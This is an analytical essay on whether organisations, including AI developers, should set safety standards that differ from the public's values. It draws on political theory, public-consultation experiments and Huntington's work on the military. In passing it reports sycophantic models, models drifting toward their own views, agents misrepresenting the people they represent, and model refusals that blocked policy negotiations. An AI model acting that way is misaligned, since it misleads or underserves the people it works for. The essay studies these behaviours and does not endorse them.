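# Should an organisation's safety standards differ from the values of the public it serves?

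## What it means for a safety standard to differ from public values

An internal safety standard is a rule that an organisation sets for itself about which risks it will accept or what it will refuse to do. Railways, armies, central banks, regulators and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have such rules. The people whom these organisations protect or endanger have their own views about which risks are worth running, and those views often differ from the rules. Political theorists have long asked whether members of parliament may depart from the views of their constituents, and the same question applies to an organisation whose rules differ from the public's views.

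A ferry company serving an island cancels an evening crossing because the forecast gives high seas, but most of the waiting passengers would gladly have travelled. They can see the waves for themselves, and one of them will miss a funeral. To describe this disagreement properly, one has to know whose values the company has departed from, whether its standard is stricter or looser than theirs, what they disagree about, and whether anyone can see the difference.

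### Four questions about a cancelled ferry

The passengers are the ferry's users, while the public is everyone the company's conduct may affect, whether or not they ever board. That includes the lifeboat crew who would have to go out if the ferry got into trouble, and the islanders waiting for the medicines on the car deck. An elected government also has a stake, since it licenses the route and perhaps pays for a daily service. These groups can want different things. The passengers would choose their risk, but the lifeboat crew have no say in whether the ferry leaves, so theirs is largely an imposed risk, meaning one that falls on people who did not choose it. A complaint that the company "ignored what people wanted" is therefore incomplete unless it is clear which people are meant.

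Whether a standard is too strict or too loose also depends on the group it is compared with. It is stricter than a group's values if it allows less risk than that group would, and looser if it allows more. The cancellation was stricter than the passengers wanted, but if the lifeboat crew would have stopped the morning sailing too, the company's rule was also looser than theirs. Excessive strictness is easier to notice, because it leaves forty angry people in a terminal by six o'clock, while nearly every crossing made under an excessively loose rule still arrives.

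The company and its passengers may disagree about facts or about values. Suppose both would cancel a sailing whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *B*, where *p* is the chance of a serious accident, *L* is how bad the accident would be and *B* is how much it is worth to arrive tonight. If the company cancels because it puts *p* at 1 in 2,000 while the passengers put it at 1 in 200,000, they disagree about a fact, and wave data might settle it. If both accept 1 in 20,000 but the company considers a drowning worse, relative to a missed funeral, than the passengers do, they disagree about values, and wave data cannot settle that. The two disagreements look identical from the quay, where all anyone sees is a closed gate. But the company takes a much smaller liberty when it corrects the passengers' estimate of the risk than when it overrules their judgment of what is worth a risk to their own lives.

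Finally, the company can be open about its rule or hide it. It might print in the timetable that it does not sail in waves above three and a half metres, or it might keep the limit secret and tell passengers that the engine has failed. The limit is the same, and passengers spend the night in the terminal either way. But passengers who believe the engine has failed can only wait for the repair, whereas if the limit is public, they can book with a rival, islanders can campaign for a bigger ship, and a minister can ask why the figure is three and a half metres and not four.

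### Delegates and trustees

The ferry company can act as what political theorists call a delegate, doing what the people it represents ask, or as a trustee, doing what it judges to be good for them. The classic statement of the trustee's case is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774). Another speaker had told the voters that their instructions should bind their member of parliament. Burke replied that their wishes ought to carry great weight with him, and that he ought to put their interest before his own, but that he would not surrender his judgement. He said that a representative owes his voters that judgement, and "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

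Burke had at least two reasons, and one can accept either without the other. He thought it absurd to decide before the discussion, and to leave the decision to people some three hundred miles from where the arguments were being heard. He also held that a member chosen by Bristol belongs to a parliament with one interest, that of the whole nation, and should not help Bristol get something plainly against the good of everybody else. Applied to the ferry, the first reason is that the captain has studied the forecast and the passengers have not. The second is that the company should consider the lifeboat crew as well as the passengers.

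Andrew Rehfeld argues in *Representation Rethought* (2009) that the choice between "delegate" and "trustee" combines three separate questions: whether a representative aims at the good of all or of a part, whether he relies on his own judgement or someone else's, and how far he responds to the threat of losing his post. With two possible answers to each question, there are eight types of representative instead of two.

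The entry *Political Representation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the delegate view most strongly with James Madison, who warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". The trustee view relies on the trustee's judgement, and Hanna Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, reads Burke as trusting a natural elite to discover what is best for the nation. For Burke, the interests this elite serves are objective. "The agricultural interest", for example, exists apart from what any farmer thinks he wants, so on this view the people represented have little standing to object.

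Pitkin did not think the delegate's position could be right as it stood either. She imagines attending a financial conference in place of a man named Jones, who has no head for figures. If her job were to act as Jones would, she would have to choose badly. She therefore rejects imitation, which leaves a choice between Jones's wishes and his welfare. Her answer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes account of both. The representative must promote the interest of the represented while treating them as people capable of action and judgement, and must not be persistently at odds with them. Fossen, in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, reads this as a point about justification. Representatives owe the represented reasons that appeal to the interests of the represented, and neither side has final authority over what those interests are. A ferry company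 that followed this view could still cancel a sailing, but it would have to justify the decision by the passengers' safety rather than its insurance premium, and listen to their objections.

Both terms fit the ferry company poorly, though, because nobody elected it. An election authorises someone to act for others and lets them remove him, whereas a ticket only buys a crossing. The lifeboat crew, who bought no ticket, have no say either. And Burke's trustee must put his constituents' interest before his own, while a company has owners who expect a return. An essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute cites two scholars of regulation, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who wrote in 2009 that firms lack independence, have little expertise in or commitment to questions of value, and represent few people beyond those with an economic stake in them. They thought this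 would be true even of firms that were sincere about regulating themselves.

Theorists have extended the idea of representation to unelected bodies, including multinational corporations, and have looked for other ways to hold them to account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven from the work of Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, including courts, supervision by states, damage to reputation, and the market. The market works only for people who can take their business elsewhere. Giving an account is a weaker form of accountability, in which the body explains what it did and why, as the United States Supreme Court does in its written opinions, even if nobody can punish it. For a private company, then, "delegate" and "trustee" are best taken as descriptions of how it treats other people's wishes, not as evidence that it has any right to act for them.

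### Expressed and considered preferences

"What the public wants" can mean its expressed preference, which is what people say or choose now in polls, purchases or ratings, or its considered preference, which is what they would want with better information and time to reflect. The passengers' expressed preference is to sail. If the company showed them the wave data and gave them an hour to discuss it, some might change their minds. In that case, the company's rule would be stricter than their expressed preference but consistent with their considered one.

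The distinction between public opinion and public values matters most where a technology is new. In *What Do We Want From AI?*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Nelson (2026) argues that an opinion poll captures views at one moment. Views of a new technology can shift quickly as people learn about it, while the values behind those views stay fairly steady. He recommends forums in which citizens study a question and discuss it before they answer. He also uses the policy scholar Barry Bozeman's term "public values" for the aims that nearly everyone in a society endorses, even if they disagree about how to reach them. In Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, over 90% supported physical safety and security as one such aim, and over 90% supported physical liberty.

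Agreement on such general values settles rather little. The ferry company and its passengers both value safety and the freedom to travel, but they differ over how much of one to give up for the other on a particular evening. Most differences between an organisation and the public are of this kind.

Considered preferences are difficult to use as a guide because hardly anyone has observed them. A company that says "you would agree with us if you knew more" may be right, or may be passing off its own opinion as the public's. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily the second can happen. In its experiment, language models voted on policy proposals on behalf of a hundred invented American voters. As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored "yes" and "no" from 0 to 100 for how well each would serve the voter in the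 short and the long run. The researchers then weighted the scores and took the higher total as the vote.

With the weight on the long run, support for restricting carbon emissions, where experts largely agree, rose from 75% under the delegate method to nearly 100%. Support for more immigration, where experts do not largely agree, rose from 59% to 92%, moving towards the answer the models gave when they had no voter to consider. The rise on carbon may seem to reflect wisdom and the rise on immigration bias, but the experiment cannot fully separate the two. The models' default answer already agreed with the experts on every question with an expert consensus, so drift towards the default would produce both results. Since the voters were invented, the figures also cannot show what actual Americans would conclude after reflection.

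Some theorists would go further. Cohen (2022) describes a school of thought which holds that every claim to know the public interest must fail. On this view, the failure is welcome because it leaves room for people to contest the claim. His examples are Chantal Mouffe, Ernesto Laclau and Nadia Urbinati.

### Where AI developers write their standards down

AI developers state their standards in documents of three kinds, and each raises the ferry questions about a different group of people.

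A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy tying dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. The developer names a capability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and decides what test result would count as having it. If a model reaches that threshold, certain protections have to be in place. The wider public has the most at stake, because people would bear the risk whether or not they had ever used the model. The threshold depends partly on a factual estimate of how likely the capability is to lead to harm and partly on a judgement of how much harm is tolerable, and readers may find the two hard to tell apart. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay objects to this "if-then" reasoning altogether. It argues that good governance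 would start from harms to people and work back through everything that contributes to them, rather than start from a hazard in the model and work forward.

A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, is a developer's document on how its model should act. It covers when the model should do as the user asks, when it should decline, and whose instructions take priority if the developer, a business customer and the user want different things. A refusal is like the cancelled ferry, because the user wants an answer that the developer has decided the model should not give. A model can also act against users' interests by giving them what they want. Fulay and colleagues connect the delegate's role to sycophancy, a model's tendency to match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth, which may please the user now and harm them later.

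A usage policy is a set of contractual rules on what customers may do with a developer's models. It might forbid fraud or some kinds of surveillance. It binds people, whereas a behaviour specification shapes the model, and the developer enforces it by warning customers or cutting off their access. It is unclear how much protection this gives, because people use products in ways that designers neither foresee nor permit. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of car makers, who must allow for "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle even where a contract prohibits it. A usage policy is also the document most likely to bring a developer into conflict with an elected government, because a government can be a customer.

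The same developer can be stricter than its users about what its model will answer while being looser than the public about which models it is willing to build.

### Three positions

One view is that an organisation should follow the public's values as the public now expresses them, because the people who bear a risk are the ones entitled to set its limit. A second view is that an organisation should keep separate standards, because protective work has its own requirements and an institution that gives way to the values of the society around it may become worse at protecting that society, as the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued about armies. A related argument is that people can gain by handing a decision to someone who cares more about one danger than they do. A third view is that an organisation should be guided by people's considered preferences, so it may depart from what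 they say today to give them what they would want on reflection.

The disagreement is about whether the public's present wishes bind an organisation or only inform it, who is entitled to call a wish mistaken, and whether a stricter standard needs less justification than a looser one. Suppose the ferry company shows its passengers the wave data, and they still want to sail after discussing it for an hour. Someone who follows the public's values would let them go, provided that the lifeboat crew and the others at risk accepted it. Someone who looks to considered preferences would probably do the same, but only because the passengers had discussed it first. A defender of separate standards could still leave the decision to the captain.

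## The case for following the public's values

A rule that lets willing passengers sail only if the lifeboat crew agree gives the crew a good deal of power over a crossing they will not make. People who want organisations to follow the public's values think the crew should have at least some of that power.

### A say in imposed risks

A passenger weighs her expected loss, *p* × *L*, against her benefit, *B*. She is the one who may drown, but she is also the one who may get to the funeral. A lifeboat volunteer faces his own *p* and *L* but has no *B*. When the company decides for him, it risks his safety for someone else's benefit. The objection is that it should not do this unless he had some part in setting the terms.

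On this argument, people should have a say in the risks that others impose on them. Requiring each person's consent would be unworkable, because every driver puts pedestrians at some small risk, and a single pedestrian who refused could close the roads. Defenders of the argument therefore ask for a share in making the rule rather than a personal veto. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, called this the principle of affected interests in *After the Revolution?* (1970): everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. The principle extends easily to companies. A developer whose model could help someone make a weapon endangers people who have never heard of the model, and on this principle they should have a say in how much danger is acceptable.

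The public may also know things the organisation does not. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, point out that the people a technology harms most are well placed to recognise the harm, and that what counts as toxic or biased language is subjective and depends on context.

The argument is strongest against standards looser than the public's values, because they expose people to dangers they would have refused. A stricter standard takes away a ferry crossing or a chatbot's answer, but usually leaves bystanders no less safe. But the islanders waiting for medicines bear a risk when the ferry stays in port, and a chatbot that will not discuss drug doses may endanger someone who has no doctor to ring.

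### Dahl's case against guardianship

The usual objection to following the public's values is that the public does not know enough to set a safety limit. Dahl examined this argument in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) as guardianship, the view that a minority with superior knowledge and virtue should govern. He traced it to Plato and considered it the most formidable rival democracy has had.

Dahl's guardian has to understand which ends are right, want to pursue them, and know which means will work. Expertise normally covers only the means. An oceanographer can predict how a ferry will behave in four-metre waves, but she can't use oceanography to work out how many missed funerals are worth accepting to prevent one drowning, and Dahl did not think any other science could settle that either. He had already made this point about nuclear strategy in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). The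 specialists knew a great deal, but the decisions still depended on how much destruction to risk and for what.

People often delegate decisions to experts while keeping final control. A patient who follows her surgeon's advice can still ask questions, get a second opinion or walk out. Guardianship requires the public to give up that control, so nobody can remove guardians who turn out to be careless or who come to confuse their own interest with everyone else's. Dahl also presumed that adults are the best judges of their own interests unless someone can show otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the would-be guardian.

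Ends and means are harder to separate than this suggests. Someone who has no idea what a smallpox outbreak would involve can hardly decide how large a chance of one to tolerate, although psychologists such as Paul Slovic question whether lay judgements of risk are mistaken merely because they differ from those of experts. Dahl could accept most of the objection, since he never claimed that publics are wise. He complained that defenders of guardianship compare real publics with ideal guardians. A fair comparison would be with real guardians, who at a company have sales targets to meet.

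Dahl's argument proves less about companies than about states, because a company's users can leave, as the patient can, although bystanders cannot. Someone who accepts the whole argument might also conclude that an elected legislature should set the limit and that companies should obey it without polling anyone. But legislatures leave many limits unset, and a developer that has to choose one still needs to know whose values to use.

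### Schroeder on the values experts should use

The philosopher S. Andrew Schroeder answers that question for scientists in "Democratic Values" (2021), and his answer also applies to anyone who sets a safety threshold. He starts from the view, now common among philosophers of science, that some technical judgements require value judgements.

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, and the results are ambiguous. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *M* the harm of releasing a dangerous model and *F* the cost of holding back a safe one. Holding back is the better choice when

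*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

An engineer who thinks a dangerous release is 99 times as bad as a needless delay should hold the model back if *p*, the probability that it is dangerous, exceeds 1%. A colleague who thinks a dangerous release is nine times as bad should hold it back only if *p* exceeds 10%. If both estimate *p* at 5% from the same tests, they will make opposite decisions, and each can describe their decision as "what the tests showed".

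Somebody has to choose the ratio of *M* to *F*. Schroeder argues that experts should use the values of the public or of its representatives. A citizen who dislikes the outcome then has the kind of reason to accept it that she has for accepting a law she voted against. He rejects two other ways in which the public might have reason to trust the result. If experts were open about the values they used, a reader with different values would have to redo the analysis, and few can. If people relied on experts who share their values, each political camp would have its own science.

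Schroeder acknowledged in a 2017 paper that following the public's values would, in effect, require some scientists to argue for policies they strongly oppose. An engineer who would stop a release at a 1% risk has to sign it at 5% if the public's ratio is nine to one. She could campaign for a stricter ratio or resign, but she could not quietly apply her own. Many people who like the idea of public values assume the public is more cautious than the experts, so this case tests whether they would still support following those values when the public accepts more risk.

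### Three voters and three safety rules

Schroeder's proposal assumes that the public has values an expert could look up. Suppose a developer asks three people which rule its model should follow for questions about dangerous pathogens: refuse everyone, answer only verified professionals, or answer everyone. Ana wants as little danger as possible. Ben, a hospital microbiologist, would prefer that the model answer only verified professionals, but he would rather it answered everyone than refused everyone. Cleo dislikes companies checking people's credentials, so she would have the model answer everyone or, failing that, nobody.

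| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Refuse everyone | Professionals only | Answer everyone |
| Ben | Professionals only | Answer everyone | Refuse everyone |
| Cleo | Answer everyone | Refuse everyone | Professionals only |

Ana and Cleo prefer refusing everyone to answering only professionals. Ana and Ben prefer answering only professionals to answering everyone. Ben and Cleo prefer answering everyone to refusing everyone. Each rule loses to another by two votes to one, so no rule is "what the majority wants", even though all three voters know what they want. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

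The developer could break the cycle by holding two successive votes. If the first is between refusing everyone and answering only professionals, and the winner then runs against answering everyone, the model will answer everyone. If the first is between answering only professionals and answering everyone, and the winner then runs against refusing everyone, the model will refuse everyone. The developer can get any of the three rules by choosing the order, and can truthfully report that a majority preferred that rule in the final vote.

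Votes on some safety rules don't produce cycles. If people can arrange the options on a line from strict to loose, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, then the median person's favourite beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. A limit on wave height probably meets this condition. The pathogen rules don't, because Cleo ranks the middle option last. She does so because that rule involves privacy as well as danger. The problem arises when a rule involves several values, as most rules about what a model may do seem to.

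### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that runs public consultations on AI, tried to write a model's rules from public input. They used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic had written its own constitution for Claude, but for one experimental model the two organisations replaced it with principles that members of the public had proposed and voted on.

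Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The survey firm's tools did not allow matching by race. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilot runs without the screen had produced poor data. They assumed this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But about four in ten had not, and those people bear some of the risks too.

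The participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and asks them to agree, disagree or pass. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. After casting at least 30 votes, participants could add statements for others to vote on. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and proposals that a constitution could not carry out, which left 275 statements. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything.

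The researchers chose among the 275 statements using a score meant to protect minorities. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that would agree and multiplied the two shares. Suppose one group contains 90% of the participants, and 95% of that group agrees with a statement, while 70% of the smaller group agrees. Overall support is 92.5%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67. A statement with 86% support in both groups is less popular overall but scores higher, at 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the less popular statement would have been included.

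Nobody had voted for that way of counting, or for the cut-off. Huang and colleagues had counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution, and they took statements from the top of the public list until they had 95 there too, partly because they thought the training was more likely to succeed with a text of similar length. These choices are defensible, and the researchers list them as subjective, but they determined which of the public's views counted as the public's values.

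The public input process produced 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own text. The company's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes both lists and estimates the overlap in concepts and values at roughly 50%. The public list gives more weight to impartiality and to accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often describes what a model should do than what it should avoid.

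The two lists also differ in strictness, though neither is stricter on every subject. Under Anthropic's principles, the model should prefer the answer "least likely to offend a sensitive audience" and the one that would be most acceptable if shared with children. The public's list is looser in calling for openness "without filter" and answers that do not judge the user, though it also rules out help with unlawful acts. Anthropic wrote far more about the dangers of AI itself. The last 15 of its 58 principles concern threats to humanity and signs that a model wants power, self-preservation or an identity of its own. The public's list has only a few such items, among them a preference for the answer least likely to "control, rule, or lead humans". This does not necessarily mean that the public tolerates more of that danger, because people in 2023 may not have thought of it.

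The researchers then trained one model on each text. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, such as age and gender, and did about as well as the other in language, mathematics and ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where one might have expected it to refuse. This answers the worry that rules from ordinary people would ruin a model. It is harder to tell whether the model did what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely it followed its principles.

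Scoring each statement by itself avoids Condorcet's cycles, because nobody ranks one statement against another. But it also leaves out the information a developer most needs, which is how to prioritise the statements when they conflict. Under the public constitution, answers should be open and unfiltered, and they should also be the least likely to cause harm to anyone. Nearly everybody can agree with both, but the participants never voted on which matters more when a chemistry question brings them into conflict.

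### Who writes the questions

Whoever runs a consultation chooses its subject, and critics suspect that companies use this choice to get the results they want. An earlier exercise offers some evidence for and against this. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans what had to be ensured before AI could be safe for people like them. OpenAI was a "committed audience", meaning it had agreed to consider the findings and respond. According to the project's report, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the organisers wanted to find out which risks developers should test for. They wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool with that in mind.

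The participants went beyond those limits, which shows that people can take a consultation in a direction its organisers had not planned. They wrote all five top-ranked statements themselves, and they cared more about oversight, public understanding and regulation than about any particular risk a test might detect. The lowest-ranked statement proposed getting rid of regulations and leaving the technology unchecked.

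Their influence on it was limited, though. One participant wrote that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". The organisers removed the statement before anyone could vote on it, under a rule against statements they could not act on. They were right that they could not act on it through a safety test. But someone who believes people should have a say in the risks imposed on them will want to know how many of the thousand agreed, and the exercise could not show this.

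### What OpenAI changed and what it declined

OpenAI's exercise of August 2025 went further than either of these, because the company set out to change rules that already governed its products. According to its own account, *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, all able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings, without reading the Model Spec, OpenAI's behaviour specification. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and OpenAI compared the two sets of rankings.

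People agreed with this automatic ranker about 80% of the time, most often on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed with it mostly on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure probably overstates slightly how well the Spec matches people's views. OpenAI notes that the ranker's earlier training had included data on human preferences, which would tend to make it agree with people even where the Spec does not.

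One change OpenAI adopted made clear that the model may write persuasive political material for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician, party or campaign, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) by the technology vendor OwnYourAI. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains that wording and gives a speech in favour of an election candidate as an acceptable request. *Enterprise AI Analysis* and *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), by another vendor, LLMBase, both report that OpenAI did not adopt two proposals with considerable support among participants. These would have let the model tailor political content to particular people or groups and produce erotica for consenting adults.

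In both cases, the company's standard stayed stricter than the participants' expressed preference, but a defender of public values should not treat the two alike. A person ranking answers to a prompt judges them from the user's position. If the prompt asks for a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, the person manipulated is the neighbour. OpenAI similarly says that the study captured individual preferences on specific prompts and did not necessarily account for wider effects, such as large-scale political persuasion aimed at individuals. The principle that people should have a say in risks imposed on them therefore gives the participants' ranking less authority here than it seems to, because the neighbour is also a member of the public and nobody consulted him.

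Erotica for adults puts most of the risk on the person who requests it, so overruling the participants needs a different reason. According to the vendors, OpenAI's reason was that safeguards needed more research and product work. In October 2025, *Fortune* (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced erotica for verified adults, citing the principle of treating "adult users like adults". *Fortune* also noted that rivals already offered sexually explicit chatbots, so the survey may have had little influence on the decision.

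The exercise also shows how much people's answers depend on how the question is asked. OpenAI concedes that participants judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. Someone who thinks an adult should get the erotic story he asks for might still oppose a rule that lets a service popular with teenagers write such stories. OpenAI inferred the proposed rules from the rankings and never took them back to the participants, so it does not know whether participants would have endorsed them.

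OpenAI could veto any change the participants wanted. Its internal review weighed their preferences against its safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way. The company also said that it was less likely to adopt a change the higher the rule stood in the Spec's order of authority. The public therefore had least influence over the rules that bind the model most firmly, such as the ban on targeted political manipulation, which has the highest level of authority, "root". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. It falls well short of that by Dahl's test, because the participants only gave advice and the company, like a guardian, kept final control.

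The veto might be tolerable if somebody else could check how the company uses it. OpenAI published the participants' responses, so outsiders can at least see some of what it overruled. In an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Nelson suggests a stronger remedy, which is to require AI firms by law to give community members and employees substantial representation on their boards. People would then have some say in the decision as well as in the survey before it.

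### What people ask for in their own words

The consultations of 2023 found a good deal of agreement, but much of it disappears when researchers let people write freely. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short texts in which people from 75 countries described how an AI model should behave. People asked for truthfulness in 49% of the texts, and no other value came up in more than a quarter.

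People meant different things even by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted a model willing to voice unpopular views. On a contested medical question, the same answer could satisfy one of these groups and seem dishonest to another. People also disagreed about how human a model should seem and about safety restrictions, which some requested and others rejected. Many distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do if asked, a distinction that a choice between two answers cannot record.

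These figures have limits. Leaving privacy out of a 40-word answer does not mean a person opposes it, and the respondents, all English-speaking crowdworkers, typically spent 13 minutes on the entire survey. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the texts agreed only moderately about which values the texts contained. Still, the contrast with Polis shows that a developer can find a consensus or a jumble of demands depending on which method it picks. Almost everyone will agree with "the AI should be truthful" when it appears on a screen, but far fewer will think to write it.

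In *CoVal*, a further analysis of OpenAI's 2025 study, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected the criteria that participants had written or rated, about 15 for each prompt. One prompt came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants on average favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that did not scold him. To produce a usable standard, the researchers cut the criteria for each prompt to no more than four that were popular and compatible. They acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

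When tested on new answers, these criteria predicted which of two answers an individual would prefer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They matched the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time. Averages are easier to predict than individual preferences, partly because averaging cancels out carelessness and partly because it hides disagreement. A standard based on the average can therefore follow the public as a whole fairly well while disappointing many of its members.

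These disagreements don't defeat the case for following public values, since legislatures face them too and still pass laws. They do so by arguing, bargaining and amending drafts, which a survey of separate individuals leaves out. But few people have time to do this for every rule in a behaviour specification.

### Agents that stand in for citizens

Software might argue on the public's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents that each interview a person about a policy and then negotiate for that person with other people's agents, while another agent drafts the agreement. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, first tested the agents with invented people and open-ended policies. The agents agreed almost at once on statements that every persona found satisfactory. To create conflict, the researchers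 had to make the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities.

With a budget, the researchers could measure how closely the agreement matched what each person wanted. Suppose someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each priority. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the agreement is 80% similar to what she wanted. Over nearly 6,000 simulated negotiations, people did better if they told their agents to write at length, to be less cooperative or to state their demands in numbers. Agents that spoke later also did better. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did better than those on four other models, and those on Mistral Large did worst.

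A citizen's influence would then depend on how well she briefs her agent and on which company's model she uses. Talkative and stubborn people also get more than their share of influence in ordinary politics, but they aren't randomly assigned a more persuasive voice. Agents may also misrepresent the people they speak for. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's own views as a debate went on, much as the trustee models did in Fulay and colleagues' experiment. Of the 6,000 planned negotiations, 53 produced no result because the models refused to discuss biological research, so developers' existing safety standards prevented a debate about what the standards should be.

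The researchers then ran the process with 746 real participants. Each person tried three versions: joining the discussion alongside AI agents, sending an agent instead, and giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. Most people preferred to take part themselves, but they rated sending an agent above relying on the single model. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. These ratings measure how people felt about the process, not whether the agents argued for what they wanted. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

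They also suggest that agents could take part in decisions that depend on information companies cannot release, such as the details of a security weakness. This would answer one of the better arguments for guardianship, that the public cannot judge what it is not allowed to see. But a person whose agent has read confidential test results cannot check whether it negotiated a good deal for her, whereas Dahl's patient could at least ask the surgeon to explain.

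## The case for separate standards: the military argument

Samuel Huntington, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that the people who defend a society should hold some values that the society rejects. The book is about military officers, but its argument would apply to any institution whose protective work requires habits the public dislikes.

### What an army needs and what its society wants

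Huntington argues that two forces shape armies. The functional imperative is the need to be able to defeat the threats a society faces. The societal imperative is the pressure to fit that society's beliefs, laws and institutions. An army might turn on the people it protects if it met only the functional imperative, but it might be unable to fight if it reflected only social values. The two imperatives conflict more when the threat is greater and when the society's convictions are stronger. A country protected by oceans and friendly neighbours can run its army much like a civilian agency.

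Huntington tried to work out how officers must think from the demands of their job. Atkinson (2023), in *Military Officers as Neo-Classical Professionals*, summarises his answer as three attitudes. Officers expect the worst of human nature, because an army that trusts its neighbours will not be ready when one of them attacks. They put the group before the individual, because soldiers may have to die to hold a bridge. They respect hierarchy, because a platoon under fire cannot debate its orders. Huntington called this outlook conservative, but he was not referring to party politics or views on tax. He thought officers in every country needed it, whatever their fellow citizens believed.

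He described American society as liberal and opposed to the military outlook on all three points. Americans expected people and nations to improve, put a citizen's rights before his duties, and admired those who questioned authority. He feared that an army of people who thought this way would be too trusting and too slow to obey.

The officers Huntington describes would tolerate less risk of foreign attack than the public would, and they would give up more of a soldier's freedom to reduce that risk. They are stricter than the public about attack but looser about other losses, so calling an institution "more cautious than the public" makes little sense without saying which danger it is cautious about.

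The United States had long avoided the problem. According to the Classics of Strategy retrospective on *The Soldier and the State*, Huntington thought liberal America dealt with its army in one of two ways. It cut its forces to almost nothing in quiet times, which he called "extirpation", and in dangerous times it remade the army in society's image until it lost its military character, which he called "transmutation". Both approaches were workable while wars were occasional and enemies had to cross an ocean. Once Soviet missiles could arrive within minutes, the country needed a large army permanently. Huntington concluded that only "the weakening of the security threat or the weakening of liberalism" could relieve the tension in the long run.

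### Objective civilian control

An army with its own values and most of the country's weapons is an obvious danger. In *Right or Wrong?*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2025) describes the central problem of his field as how to have a military strong enough to protect a society and obedient enough not to threaten it.

One way to keep an army under civilian control is to fill it with people who think like the civilians in charge. Huntington called this subjective control and thought it would ruin the army, because each group that came to power would remake the officer corps to suit itself. He preferred "objective civilian control", in which civilians let officers run their own profession, and officers in return stay out of politics and obey any legitimate government. The government decides whether to defend an ally and what would count as success, while officers decide how to take a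 hill and how to train the soldiers for it. Officers may advise against a war, but they fight it if the government insists.

Huntington's argument gives officers less freedom than Burke claimed for members of parliament, because an officer cannot refuse to fight a war. It also answers part of Dahl's objection to rule by guardians, because Huntington wants officers to have authority only over means.

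Whether the bargain works depends on how cleanly technical questions can be separated from political ones. Risa Brooks argues in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020) that this separation often fails in practice, as in President Obama's 2009 review of the Afghan war. His generals pressed for many more troops. Their commander, Stanley McChrystal, later said that the war was the civilian leaders' responsibility, but that as a "technician" he had needed the troops to meet his objectives. But the number of troops largely determines how long a war lasts and what it costs, which are political questions. Accounts of the review suggest that the generals played down political obstacles to their plan and gave little attention to alternatives that might have served Obama's aim better. Civilians also involve themselves in military matters, and Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy, showed that Lincoln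 and Churchill routinely intervened in operations and even tactics.

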